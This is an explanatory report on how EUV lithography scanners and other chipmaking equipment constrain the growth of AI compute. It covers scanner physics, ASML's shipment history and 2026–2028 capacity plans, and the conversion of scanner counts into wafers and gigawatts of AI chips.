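# How lithography scanners and other chipmaking equipment limit the growth of AI compute

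## What a lithography scanner does and why it can limit AI compute

A lithography scanner is a machine that uses light to project the pattern of a computer chip onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Chipmakers print the transistors and wiring of practically every processor and memory chip this way. For the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, including those that train and run AI models, they use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light scanners, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The world's stock of EUV scanners therefore limits how many advanced chips factories can make in a year, which indirectly limits the growth of AI compute, the total calculating power of the chips that do AI work.

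Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that scanners will become the main constraint on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. He starts from how long each part of the supply chain takes to expand. A data centre takes less than a year to build. A chip factory takes two to three years, and then needs scanners from a company whose own suppliers grow slowly. Earlier shortages, first of chip packaging and then of electric power, arose in simpler industries with shorter lead times.

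### Building a chip in layers

A chip factory, or fab, makes many copies of the same chip side by side on a silicon wafer, usually 300 millimetres across. It builds the transistors first, then adds many levels of metal wiring above to connect them. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and every layer goes through much the same cycle.

ASML's annual report for 2025 divides that cycle into seven steps. The fab first deposits a thin film on the wafer, which may be a conductor, an insulator or a semiconductor. Next it coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. The third step is lithography. Inside the scanner, light passes through or bounces off a mask, a plate that bears the pattern for this one layer, and the scanner's optics shrink the image and focus it on the resist. With the usual type of resist, the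 areas that light strikes become soluble (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*). The fab then bakes and develops the wafer, which washes those areas away and uncovers the film beneath them. Reactive gases etch away the uncovered film while the remaining resist shields the rest. On some layers the fab also fires ions into the wafer to tune how well parts of it conduct electricity. Finally it strips off the leftover resist, and the wafer is ready for the next film.

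The scanner performs only one of these steps, and that step neither adds nor removes material. Patel estimates that it still accounts for about 30% of the cost of an advanced processor chip. Each pattern must also line up with the ones below it, and Patel says this alignment, which engineers call overlay, must be accurate to within roughly 3 nanometres (a nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre).

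A scanner prints the wafer piece by piece. It sweeps the image across a rectangle of 26 by 33 millimetres, with the mask and the wafer moving in opposite directions, then shifts the wafer and repeats the sweep, dozens of times, until it has covered the whole wafer. Covering one wafer once counts as one exposure, and the number of wafers that a scanner exposes per hour is its throughput. The rectangle also limits the size of a chip. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) gives its area, 858 square millimetres, as the maximum for standard equipment. A 300-millimetre wafer, with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, has room for at most 82 chips of that size, and fewer in practice because rectangles do not fit neatly into a circle. The largest AI processors come close to this maximum size. Li notes that some wafers hold thousands of chips and others only a few dozen. Wafers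 of AI processors are in the second group.

### Wavelength, aperture and the smallest printable feature

How fine a pattern a scanner can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the scanner can print, also called the resolution. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The coefficient k₁ depends on the rest of the process, including the resist, the mask design and how light falls on the mask. ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k₁.

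The formula follows from diffraction. Light spreads out as it leaves the mask, and finer patterns spread it over wider angles. If the optics don't collect the light at the widest angles, they cannot reproduce the fine detail on the wafer. Shorter wavelengths spread less and a larger aperture collects more of the light, so both let the scanner print smaller features.

Three kinds of scanner matter for advanced chips. The oldest, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners, project light of 193 nanometres through a film of water, which allows a numerical aperture (NA) above 1 and as high as 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres. The standard version, low-NA, has an aperture of 0.33, and the newer, more expensive version, High-NA, has an aperture of 0.55. The resolution is 38 nanometres for an immersion scanner (ASML, *TWINSCAN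 NXT:1980Fi*), 13 nanometres for low-NA EUV (Middleton, 2024, *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography*) and 8 nanometres for High-NA EUV (ASML, *TWINSCAN EXE*). Dividing each resolution by λ/NA gives the k₁ that the scanner achieves.

| Scanner | λ (nm) | NA | λ/NA (nm) | Quoted resolution (nm) | Implied k₁ | Floor at k₁ = 0.25 (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 143 | 38 | 0.27 | 35.7 |
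| Low-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 40.9 | 13 | 0.32 | 10.2 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 24.5 | 8 | 0.33 | 6.1 |

Immersion scanners have almost no room left to improve their resolution. ASML was already shipping one with an aperture of 1.35 and a resolution of 36.5 nanometres in 2007, according to *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007). That is less than a nanometre above the physical limit. Any further large improvement required a shorter wavelength. The wavelength of EUV light is about 14 times shorter, but resolution improved only about threefold because the aperture fell from 1.35 to 0.33. Most materials, including lenses, absorb EUV light, so the optics consist of mirrors in a vacuum, and large apertures are much harder to achieve with mirrors. High-NA scanners recover part of the loss by printing features 1.7 times smaller than low-NA scanners do,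 which allows 2.9 times as many transistors on the same area (1.7 squared). Their use in volume production has only begun. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) dates the first such processor, made by Intel, to July 2026.

### Which chips need EUV

The chips in question are logic chips and DRAM. Logic chips do the calculating, and they include central processors, graphics processors (GPUs) and the other accelerators that run AI models. DRAM is the working memory that supplies them with data, and it holds its contents only while the power is on. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of several DRAM chips that sits right beside the processor. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the three critical inputs to a frontier AI chip are logic dies (single chips cut from a wafer), HBM stacks, and the advanced packaging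 that joins them.

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node. Logic nodes have names that look like lengths, such as 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, but these are no longer measurements, and a smaller number only means a later and denser generation. For example, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced logic chips, uses low-NA scanners for its 3-nanometre node, and these scanners cannot print anything finer than 13 nanometres in a single exposure. Memory makers name their nodes with codes such as 1b and 1c.

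A fab can print a layer that is too fine for one immersion exposure by splitting the pattern over several exposures and etches, a technique called multipatterning, so optics alone doesn't force a chipmaker to switch to EUV at a particular node. But multipatterning adds many steps. At the 7-nanometre node, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, DUV multipatterning takes up to 34 patterning steps where EUV takes nine. Each additional step takes time and adds another chance of a defect. Both problems get worse below 7 nanometres, which is why leading logic makers moved their finest layers to EUV. Patel dates EUV's arrival in mass production to around 2020. DRAM makers faced the same choice with a cheaper product to sell. Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of ASML, which sells the scanners, credits a lower cost per EUV exposure for the wider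 use of EUV in DRAM during 2025. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* now lists both leading-edge DRAM and 2-nanometre logic as uses for its current low-NA scanner.

DUV scanners print most of the layers even on the most advanced chips. Patel counts about 70 masks for a 3-nanometre wafer, of which 20 need EUV, while Tom's Hardware gives a looser figure of a handful of critical layers. This difference matters because the number of EUV exposures per wafer determines how many wafers a given fleet of EUV scanners can process.

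### From exposures to compute

The link between scanners and AI can be written as an identity, a statement that is true by definition once each term has its meaning:

AI compute made per year = (exposures available ÷ exposures per wafer) × share of wafers used for AI × chips per wafer × performance per chip

In an example with invented numbers, a fleet of EUV scanners provides 40 million exposures a year and each wafer needs 20, so the fabs can finish 2 million wafers a year. If a tenth of those wafers carry AI chips and each yields 50 working chips, the fabs make 10 million AI chips a year. Multiplying that number by the calculating speed of one chip gives their total compute.

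The supply of tools directly limits only the first factor, the number of exposures available. This equals the number of scanners times their throughput, the hours in a year, and their availability, which is the share of time they are able to run. Process engineers decide how many EUV exposures a wafer needs. The share of wafers used for AI depends on what buyers of AI chips will pay compared with makers of phones and PCs. Chips per wafer depends on chip size and yield, the fraction of chips that work, and performance depends heavily on design. Suppose that in one year exposures grow by 15%, the AI share rises from 10% to 15% of wafers, and each chip becomes 30% faster. AI compute then more than doubles (1.15 × 1.5 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2), with the growth in exposures contributing the least.

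Scanners could matter little for AI at first and a great deal later, because AI can initially take over logic capacity from other products. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, but over 90% of the HBM and advanced packaging. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottleneck that year. Epoch inferred these shares from revenues and assumed prices because companies do not publish their wafer counts, but an error large enough to reverse the contrast seems unlikely. If total output stayed constant and AI's use of logic wafers doubled every year from 12%, it would reach 96% after three years. After that, making more AI wafers would require more total exposures or fewer exposures per wafer. Patel says capacity can no longer be shifted easily from phones and PCs to AI, which is hard to reconcile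 with the 12% estimate unless AI's share has risen steeply since. Other buyers also use the remaining capacity. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter*, demand for advanced chips of all kinds already exceeds what the EUV fleet can produce.

The identity also needs a separate calculation for memory, because a DRAM wafer takes a different number of exposures than a logic wafer. Logic and DRAM draw on the same supply of EUV scanners. An accelerator is useless without its memory, so whichever of the two is in shorter supply limits the output of finished AI chips.

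### Shipments and the installed base

Exposures come from all the scanners working in fabs, called the installed base, not just those ASML delivers in a given year. Each year's shipments add to the installed base, but the two can grow at different rates, and confusing those rates can easily make a forecast badly wrong.

A hypothetical fleet starts with 200 identical scanners that never wear out, and the maker adds 20 in the first year. From the second year on, the maker either continues to ship 20 a year or doubles its shipments to 40 a year.

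| Year | Fleet with 20 a year | Growth | Fleet with 40 a year from year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 10% | 220 | 10% |
| 2 | 240 | 9% | 260 | 18% |
| 3 | 260 | 8% | 300 | 15% |
| 4 | 280 | 8% | 340 | 13% |

Capacity rises every year even if shipments do not grow. Doubling shipments, which would take a huge effort at any factory, raises capacity growth in the second year from 9% to 18%. If shipments instead grew by 30% every year, the fleet would grow by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 14% in the third and only about 25% in the tenth. When ASML (2026) reported its second-quarter results in July, it planned to raise its low-NA production capacity, around 65 scanners in 2026, by 30% for 2027. That increase applies to the number of scanners ASML can make each year, so it will not make leading-edge wafer capacity grow by 30%. The date of the plan also matters, because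 companies revised such plans several times during 2026.

Real fleets differ from the toy model in two ways, so the number of scanners only approximates the number of exposures they can make. First, scanners retire, though slowly. ASML says that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use. Most of those are DUV machines, and some now belong to second owners who make simpler chips, so the figure is weak evidence of how long an EUV scanner stays useful at the leading edge. Second, scanners differ in speed. The current low-NA EUV model has a specified throughput of 220 wafers per hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor, so one new machine adds as much capacity as about 1.4 older ones. ASML also upgrades machines already installed in fabs.

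The task is to estimate how fast leading-edge wafer capacity could grow given the supply of tools, or to judge someone else's estimate. Leading-edge wafer capacity is the number of wafers a year that fabs can process on the most advanced logic and memory nodes. The first step is to count the scanners in fabs and on order. The second is to convert that count into wafers and then into gigawatts of AI chips, where a gigawatt is enough chips to fill a data centre drawing that much power, and to estimate how much of the scanner fleet could be used for AI chips. Growth beyond the announced plans depends on ASML's assembly halls and on its suppliers of mirrors, light sources and stages, so the third step is to examine those, followed by the other machines in a fab, any of which might run short first. The fourth is to consider multipatterning, older nodes and rival technologies as ways around EUV.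 The last is to estimate how fast toolmakers could expand if buyers would pay almost any price for more chips, and to combine the answers into a rate of growth.

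## Counting the scanners: shipments, installed base and announced capacity

ASML shipped its first EUV model for volume production, the NXE:3400B, in 2017. By the end of 2025 it had sold a little over 300 EUV scanners, nearly all of them low-NA. In a July video interview about its results, ASML (2026) said it expected to ship about 65 more low-NA machines during 2026.

| Year | Low-NA | High-NA | All EUV | Cumulative low-NA | Cumulative EUV |
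|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2018 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 29 | 29 |
| 2019 | 26 | 0 | 26 | 55 | 55 |
| 2020 | 31 | 0 | 31 | 86 | 86 |
| 2021 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 128 | 128 |
| 2022 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 168 | 168 |
| 2023 | 53 | 0 | 53 | 221 | 221 |
| 2024 | 42 | 2 | 44 | 263 | 265 |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | 48 | 307 | 313 |
| 2026 (expected) | about 65 | no figure announced | – | about 372 | – |

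The counts up to 2024 are the commonly quoted ones and should be right to within a few machines a year. For estimates that depend on these counts, the unit tables in ASML's annual reports are a better source.

Cumulative sales roughly equal the installed base. The table leaves out roughly 20 research and pre-production machines from before 2017, which did little or no volume production. It includes scanners that chipmakers and research institutes use for development, and any that have since been retired. Neither ASML nor its customers publish a count of scanners running production wafers. About 300 low-NA machines at the end of 2025 is a reasonable working figure, but the number used for production is probably somewhat lower.

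### Shipped scanners and sold scanners

Except in the 2026 row, the table counts a scanner in the year ASML recognised revenue from its sale, which can be months after the scanner left the factory. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, ASML began doing part of the final testing at customers' fabs instead of at its own site. Customers got their scanners sooner, but ASML could recognise the revenue only after they had accepted them. In 2022 it shipped more than 50 EUV scanners but recognised revenue on 40. Some of the 53 scanners in the 2023 row had therefore reached fabs in 2022, and most of the apparent jump between the two years comes from accounting. The two-year average, about 46 a year, better reflects how fast ASML was building scanners.

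The delay is longer for High-NA machines because customers are still qualifying a new technology. ASML shipped the first one in December 2023 and recognised the first revenue a year later. In its January 2026 results interview, ASML reported that Intel had accepted its first EXE:5200B, the High-NA model meant for volume production. According to a summary of an earlier analyst call in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), larger High-NA shipments will start only in 2028, and revenue will be uneven until then. The six High-NA machines in the table are therefore a minimum for the number in fabs.

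Timing also matters within a year. ASML expects sales of €14.2 billion to €15.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). That is about a third of the full-year total. If a few scanners slip from December into January, the 2026 count could fall short of 65 even if ASML's production rate has not changed. Scanners that arrive in December also expose almost no wafers that year, because the fab must first install and test them.

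### Why 2025 appears as both 44 and 48

ASML sold 48 EUV scanners in 2025, of which 44 were low-NA and the other four almost certainly High-NA. Sources give both 48 and 44 as the year's total. ASML's quarterly interviews account for three of those four, with revenue recognised on one High-NA system in the third quarter (ASML, 2025) and on two more in the fourth quarter. Revenue on the remaining one would then have been recognised in the first half of the year.

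ASML expects its EUV business to grow by about 45% in 2026, which fits this reading. Going from 44 to 65 low-NA scanners is an increase of 48%, whereas going from 48 to 65 would be 35%. This is only a rough check, because the 45% refers to revenue, which also depends on prices and High-NA sales.

Comparing 48 with 65 underestimates how much ASML raised its output, because 48 includes all EUV scanners while 65 includes only low-NA ones. The low-NA figure of 44 is also the total for all EUV in 2024, so a table that lists 44 for both years may be correct for each and still hide growth.

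High-NA and low-NA scanners need separate columns because one High-NA exposure can replace several low-NA exposures on the finest layers. ASML says that certain layers of Intel's 18A process are qualified on both types of scanner, so the handful of High-NA machines adds some capacity. But a total that counts each High-NA machine as one low-NA machine has no clear conversion into wafer output.

### The 2022 plan for 90 scanners a year

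In November 2022 ASML told investors that it would raise its yearly capacity to about 90 low-NA EUV scanners and 600 DUV scanners by 2025 or 2026. It also aimed for 20 High-NA scanners a year by 2027 or 2028. Low-NA sales in 2025 were less than half of the planned capacity, and the 65 expected for 2026 would still fall 25 short of it.

Weak orders explain most of the gap up to 2025. A slump in chip sales had already begun when ASML announced the plan. Memory makers cut their investment in 2023, and in 2024 Intel and Samsung slowed down some of their new fabs. Each new scanner model also processed more wafers than the one before, so customers needed fewer machines for the same output. Spending on AI took a long time to reach ASML. As late as October 2025, the company expected AI investment to show up only partly in 2026 orders, with more of the effect in later years, according to StatementDog's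 summary of the analyst call. ASML reported EUV orders of €3.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and €7.4 billion in the fourth.

Customers wanted more scanners in 2026 than they could get, so weak orders cannot explain that year's output, and ASML had every reason to build 90 if it could. It had probably prepared much of the floor space for the 2022 plan but had not hired all the people or secured all the parts. Two later reports support this. On the July 2026 call, summarised in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), ASML said its expansion for 2027 and 2028 would use existing buildings and needed no new cleanrooms. In September, JPMorgan analysts who had met ASML's finance chief wrote that the limit was the speed of EUV assembly, not the supply chain, according to KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*.

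DUV immersion scanners went through a smaller version of the same cycle. Demand fell during 2025, and when it recovered, production had what ASML (2026) called "a bit of a slow start". A toolmaker that cuts production for lack of orders needs time to return to its earlier rate, and longer to exceed it, so a capacity figure for a distant year is weak evidence of how many scanners will ship. Some forecasts also still treat ASML's 2022 target of 90 low-NA EUV scanners a year as though the company had reached it. Under the present plan, low-NA output will first exceed 90 in 2028.

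### How the plan moved during 2026

In January 2026 ASML had no public unit target and said only that EUV revenue would rise significantly. It gave unit figures in April and has changed them since, so a forecast that cites "ASML's guidance" needs to give the month.

| Date in 2026 | Low-NA in 2026 | Low-NA in 2027 | Low-NA in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | at least 60 | at least 80, if demand supports it | – |
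| July | about 65 | 30% more (about 85) | another 30% under study (about 110) |
| September, from JPMorgan | – | – | looking for ways to exceed 110 |
| October | – | no new figure | looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase |

The April figures were minimums, and ASML made the one for 2027 conditional on customer demand. In its July results release, ASML dropped that condition and treated the 30% increase for 2027 as a plan, but it was only "investigating" another 30% for 2028. ASML describes the 65 scanners of 2026 as capacity in the release, but speaks of shipping them in the interview published with it. Capacity and shipments are the same in a year when customers take every machine ASML can finish, but they differed from 2023 to 2025, so a capacity figure from one period cannot simply be compared with shipments from another.

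"Another 30%" could mean 30% of 2027 capacity, which gives about 110 scanners in 2028 (65 × 1.3 × 1.3), or 30% of the 2026 figure, which gives 104 (65 × 1.6). The JPMorgan note's figure of 110 supports the first reading.

The figure for 2028 was also less firm than the one for 2027, but some news reports omitted this difference. Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment* described both increases as plans that ASML had announced in July. That description was more accurate by October, when Fouquet, the chief executive, spoke of supply "as currently planned for both 2027 and 2028" and said that it would not fully meet demand. Evertiq reports that he also said ASML was looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase in 2028, but he gave no new number. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) quotes him as looking for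 more capacity "especially in 2028 and beyond", which suggests that little can still change for 2027. It also reports that ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September.

For a forecast made at the end of 2026, sensible central figures are about 85 low-NA scanners in 2027 and about 110 in 2028. The 2027 figure is based on a stated plan and orders already received. The 2028 figure could be higher if ASML finds the extra capacity, or lower if assembly does not speed up as hoped. ASML will update its longer-term outlook at its Capital Markets Day for investors on 10 June 2027.

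ASML's revenue forecasts changed even faster than its unit figures. In January it expected sales of €34 billion to €39 billion in 2026, and repeated an older forecast of €44 billion to €60 billion for 2030. By October it expected €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026, which would reach the bottom of its 2030 range four years early. Part of that growth comes from upgrades, service and other machines, so it does not measure the growth in EUV scanners. The revision still shows that ASML badly misjudged demand within a single year, despite having unusually good information about its customers' plans.

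### Orders for 2027 to 2030

At the end of 2025, ASML had unfilled orders worth €38.8 billion, of which €25.5 billion were for EUV. At an assumed average of €250 million per scanner, the EUV orders would cover about 100 machines, which is all of 2026's output and a little under half of 2027's. High-NA scanners cost far more than low-NA ones, so a few of them among these orders would lower the count.

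ASML's 2026 results releases do not report new orders in euros, so order coverage has to be estimated from statements by managers and analysts. In July ASML was close to having all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and had received a large number for 2028. By September, according to the JPMorgan note, most new EUV orders were for delivery in 2028. The analysts also expected Intel to become "a meaningful customer again" in 2027, and listed Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, among emerging new customers.

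Much less information is available for 2029 and 2030. Xinhua reports that some customers were "expressing interest" in placing orders for those years, but this does not commit them to buy, and ASML has not published output figures for either year. Still, customers rarely ask about machines three or four years ahead unless they fear they will not get them otherwise. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML also plans to raise prices from 2027, with the full effect in 2028, which is consistent with demand exceeding supply.

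Long-term agreements explain part of this change. ASML says chipmakers have signed them with their own customers and can therefore commit to equipment further ahead than usual. This makes a repeat of 2023, when demand fell soon after ASML announced an expansion, less likely in 2027 and 2028. The agreements offer less protection after that, because chipmakers can postpone orders and the agreements themselves depend on AI companies continuing to spend.

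### DUV immersion scanners

ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026, roughly as many as in 2025. It plans to add 30% for 2027 and in July was studying another 30% for 2028, the same percentages as for EUV. Output would be about 170 in 2027 and, if the second increase compounds, about 220 in 2028. ASML would still make two immersion scanners for every low-NA EUV scanner.

The immersion figures convert less directly into leading-edge capacity. Export rules keep EUV scanners out of China, but Chinese chipmakers can still buy many DUV machines, and China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales in 2026. Some of the 130 immersion scanners will therefore go to fabs that have no EUV, and others will make older kinds of chips elsewhere. However, chipmakers can also add leading-edge capacity by moving some of the world's large stock of existing immersion scanners to more advanced lines.

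The 130 also cannot be compared with the 600 DUV scanners in the 2022 plan, because the 600 included dry DUV scanners, which work without the film of water and print coarser layers. ASML expects shipments of dry scanners to rise considerably in 2026 as well but has not given a number.

### Numbers that look like scanner counts

The quarterly sales figures in ASML's releases cover new lithography systems of every type, not just EUV. The company sold 67 systems in the first quarter of 2026, 86 in the second and 113 in the third, and most of these 266 machines are DUV. ASML expects to ship only about 65 low-NA EUV scanners in the entire year.

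The same releases list 12, 5 and 8 used systems for those three quarters. A used scanner gives its new owner more capacity, but it was already part of the world's installed base, so adding these 25 machines to the 266 new ones would count them twice.

The term "Installed Base Management" can also mislead. It is ASML's name for its service and upgrade business, whose sales rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter to €3.3 billion in the third. When ASML says this business will grow by over 30% in 2026, it means revenue. The fleet of low-NA scanners grows more slowly, from about 307 to 372. Upgrades add capacity by raising the throughput of existing scanners, but they don't change the number of scanners. Many upgrades are software that takes little machine time to install.

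New reports can also repeat old guidance. The September story in KSL still gave ASML's 2027 output as at least 80 scanners, the April figure, although July's 30% increase had implied about 85. The two figures are compatible because 80 was a minimum, but a reader who compared 80 with the story's figure of 110 for 2028 would calculate growth of 38%, rather than the 30% ASML had proposed.

### The low-NA fleet through 2028

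Adding the planned shipments to past sales gives a first projection of the fleet. The projection assumes that no scanners retire and that ASML ships exactly what it has planned or was studying in July.

| Year | Low-NA scanners shipped | Cumulative at year-end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | 307 |
| 2026 | 65 | 372 |
| 2027 | 85 | 457 |
| 2028 | 110 | 567 |

The total for 2028 does not depend much on the open questions about that year. With the lower reading of "another 30%", it would be 561. If ASML shipped 120 scanners in 2028 instead of 110, it would be 577, less than 2% higher. An error of ten machines in the count of past sales would change the total by the same amount.

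The year-end total also overstates the fleet's capacity during the year. If deliveries were spread evenly over 2028, customers would have about 512 low-NA scanners on average, and fewer in operation because each new one takes time to install. The 110 scanners delivered that year would make most of their exposures in 2029 and later.

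## Converting scanners into wafers and gigawatts of AI chips

At ASML's planned rate of output, chipmakers would have about 512 low-NA scanners on average during 2028. How many wafers those scanners can process depends on how fast they work, how much of the time they are able to run, and how many EUV exposures each wafer needs. For one scanner, the yearly number of exposures is:

exposures per scanner per year = wafers per hour × availability × 8,760

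The last number is the hours in a year. Dividing by the exposures that each wafer needs gives the number of wafers that one scanner can support:

wafers per scanner per year = exposures per scanner per year ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

A scanner that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 591,000 exposures a year (75 × 0.9 × 8,760). If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, the scanner supports about 29,600 wafers a year, or roughly 2,500 a month. A fab that processes 50,000 such wafers a month would need about 20 scanners.

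### EUV exposures per wafer

A layer that a fab prints in two EUV passes counts as two exposures. Chipmakers rarely publish their exposure counts, but Patel's count for 3-nanometre logic is 20. Later nodes will probably need more. ASML expects the number of EUV layers to rise at the 1.4-nanometre node and again at the 1-nanometre node, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*. Exposures could grow faster than layers. On the July 2026 call transcribed by StatementDog, ASML said that both logic and DRAM makers would increasingly split single layers over several low-NA exposures.

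DRAM wafers need fewer EUV exposures, and the number differs widely between makers. Samsung announced in 2021 that its 14-nanometre DRAM used EUV on five layers. Micron uses only DUV to make its 1b generation, which it stacks into high-bandwidth memory.

The number of EUV layers in DRAM is also rising. ASML told analysts in July that the 1b and 1c generations, whose production is growing fast, use more EUV layers than before, again citing lower cost, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). A more compact memory cell called 4F², which DRAM makers are developing for later generations, would add both EUV and DUV layers, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). ASML profits from every extra layer, so its forecasts deserve some caution, but Micron has since adopted EUV for the generation after 1b, which fits the trend.

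### From one gigawatt to 3.5 scanners

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), Patel worked out how many scanners are needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre that uses Rubin, the accelerator Nvidia planned to release in late 2026. He estimated that one gigawatt needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of DRAM.

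At 20 exposures each, the 3-nanometre wafers need 1.1 million exposures. Patel put the total for all three kinds of wafer at roughly 2 million, without giving separate counts for the 5-nanometre and DRAM wafers. Those 176,000 wafers share the remaining 900,000 exposures, or about five each. If a 5-nanometre wafer needs between 10 and 20, a DRAM wafer needs between 4.6 and 4.9.

| Wafer type | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV exposures per wafer | Exposures per gigawatt |
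|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | 10 to 20 (assumed) | about 0.1 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 5 (implied) | about 0.8 million |
| Total | 231,000 | – | about 2 million |

Patel then assumed that a scanner exposes 75 wafers an hour and is available 90% of the time, which gives the 591,000 exposures a year in the example above. Two million exposures therefore take 3.4 scanners, which he rounded up to three and a half.

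The ratio applies to all installed scanners, so every 3.5 of them can make the chips for another gigawatt in each year that they run. If they made only AI chips, the 85 low-NA scanners that ASML plans to ship in 2027 would raise yearly output by about 24 gigawatts (85 ÷ 3.5) once they had all been running for a full year.

Patel's count of 3-nanometre wafers looks high. One gigawatt divided among 55,000 wafers is about 18 kilowatts per wafer, or about 450 watts per chip if each wafer yields 40 working chips of the largest printable size. A Rubin package contains two such chips and draws roughly 2 kilowatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip, not counting the rest of the server or the cooling. At that power, the accelerators for one gigawatt would take at most 25,000 wafers. The other 30,000 would have to supply other processors and network chips, or cover a lower yield, but Patel did not break the number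 down. If a gigawatt needed only half as many 3-nanometre wafers, the total would fall to 1.45 million exposures and the number of scanners needed to about 2.5.

The ratio also applies to only one generation of accelerators. If later chips drew more power per unit of silicon area, a gigawatt of them would require fewer wafers, while chips with more memory would require more DRAM wafers.

### Specified throughput by model

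ASML has raised the throughput of its current low-NA model, the NXE:3800E, several times. At launch in 2024, the machine could process more than 195 wafers an hour, and ASML promised an upgrade to 220, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*. An ASML speaker's 2025 abstract for a conference held by SEMI, an industry association, gives a productivity gain of 38%, which matches an increase from the older model's 160 wafers an hour to 220. In April 2026, ASML reported a further increase to 230. Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* calls this faster version the PEP-E.

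ASML also raised the specification of its next model, the NXE:3800F, from 250 to 260 wafers an hour, and expects low-NA EUV scanners to reach 330 in 2031 with a more powerful light source. The NXE:3800F will add little capacity at first. In the October interview transcribed in *ASML Holding NV* (2026), finance chief Roger Dassen said that ASML would ship it only in small quantities in 2027 and that the real benefit would come in 2028 and later. He also gave a figure of 330 wafers an hour for 2027, but for the main immersion scanners shipping that year, not for EUV.

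| Scanner | Type | Specified wafers per hour | Dose for that figure (mJ/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D | Low-NA | 160 | 30 |
| NXE:3800E, at launch | Low-NA | 195 | 30 |
| NXE:3800E, from 2026 | Low-NA | 230 | 30 |
| NXE:3800F, from 2027 | Low-NA | 260 | – |
| Low-NA target for 2031 | Low-NA | 330 | – |
| EXE:5000 | High-NA | 110 | 50 |
| EXE:5200B | High-NA | 175 | – |

The two High-NA throughputs come from Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*. Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* reports that the EXE:5200B reached 135 wafers an hour in acceptance testing and that its availability was still below that of mature production machines.

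This comparison understates the contribution of High-NA scanners on layers where one High-NA exposure replaces several low-NA exposures. Logic and DRAM makers have reported layers where it replaces three. On those layers, a High-NA scanner running at 135 wafers an hour does the work of 405 low-NA exposures an hour, compared with 135 on layers that a low-NA scanner can print in one pass.

### Why fabs expose fewer wafers than the specification

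Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is about a third of the 230 specified for the NXE:3800E. His only explanation was that he was ignoring throughput improvements for simplicity. Higher doses, interruptions, idle time and older scanners in the fleet can together account for much of the gap.

Dose is the amount of light energy that reaches each square centimetre of resist. ASML specifies the NXE:3800E's throughput at 30 millijoules per square centimetre, but fine patterns often need more. EUV light has far fewer photons than DUV light for the same energy, so random variation in where they land can ruin small features. A higher dose evens out this variation, but the scanner then has to sweep more slowly or use a stronger light source. ASML specifies the High-NA EXE:5000's throughput at 50 millijoules per square centimetre, so the two scanners' throughputs are not directly comparable.

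Doubling the dose cuts throughput by less than half, because the scanner also spends time loading wafers, aligning them and moving between parts of each wafer. At 230 wafers an hour, each wafer takes 15.7 seconds. If half of that is exposure time, doubling the dose to 60 millijoules raises the time per wafer to 23.5 seconds and lowers throughput to about 153 wafers an hour.

Fabs also lose scanner time to changing masks, running test wafers, and stripping and re-exposing wafers on which a layer came out misaligned. A scanner may stand idle because another machine in the line has broken down or fallen behind. This idle time still counts as available, since the scanner is able to run. If idle time takes 15% of the available hours, and tests, repeats and mask changes take 10% of the rest, the NXE:3800E in this example drops from 153 to about 117 useful exposures an hour.

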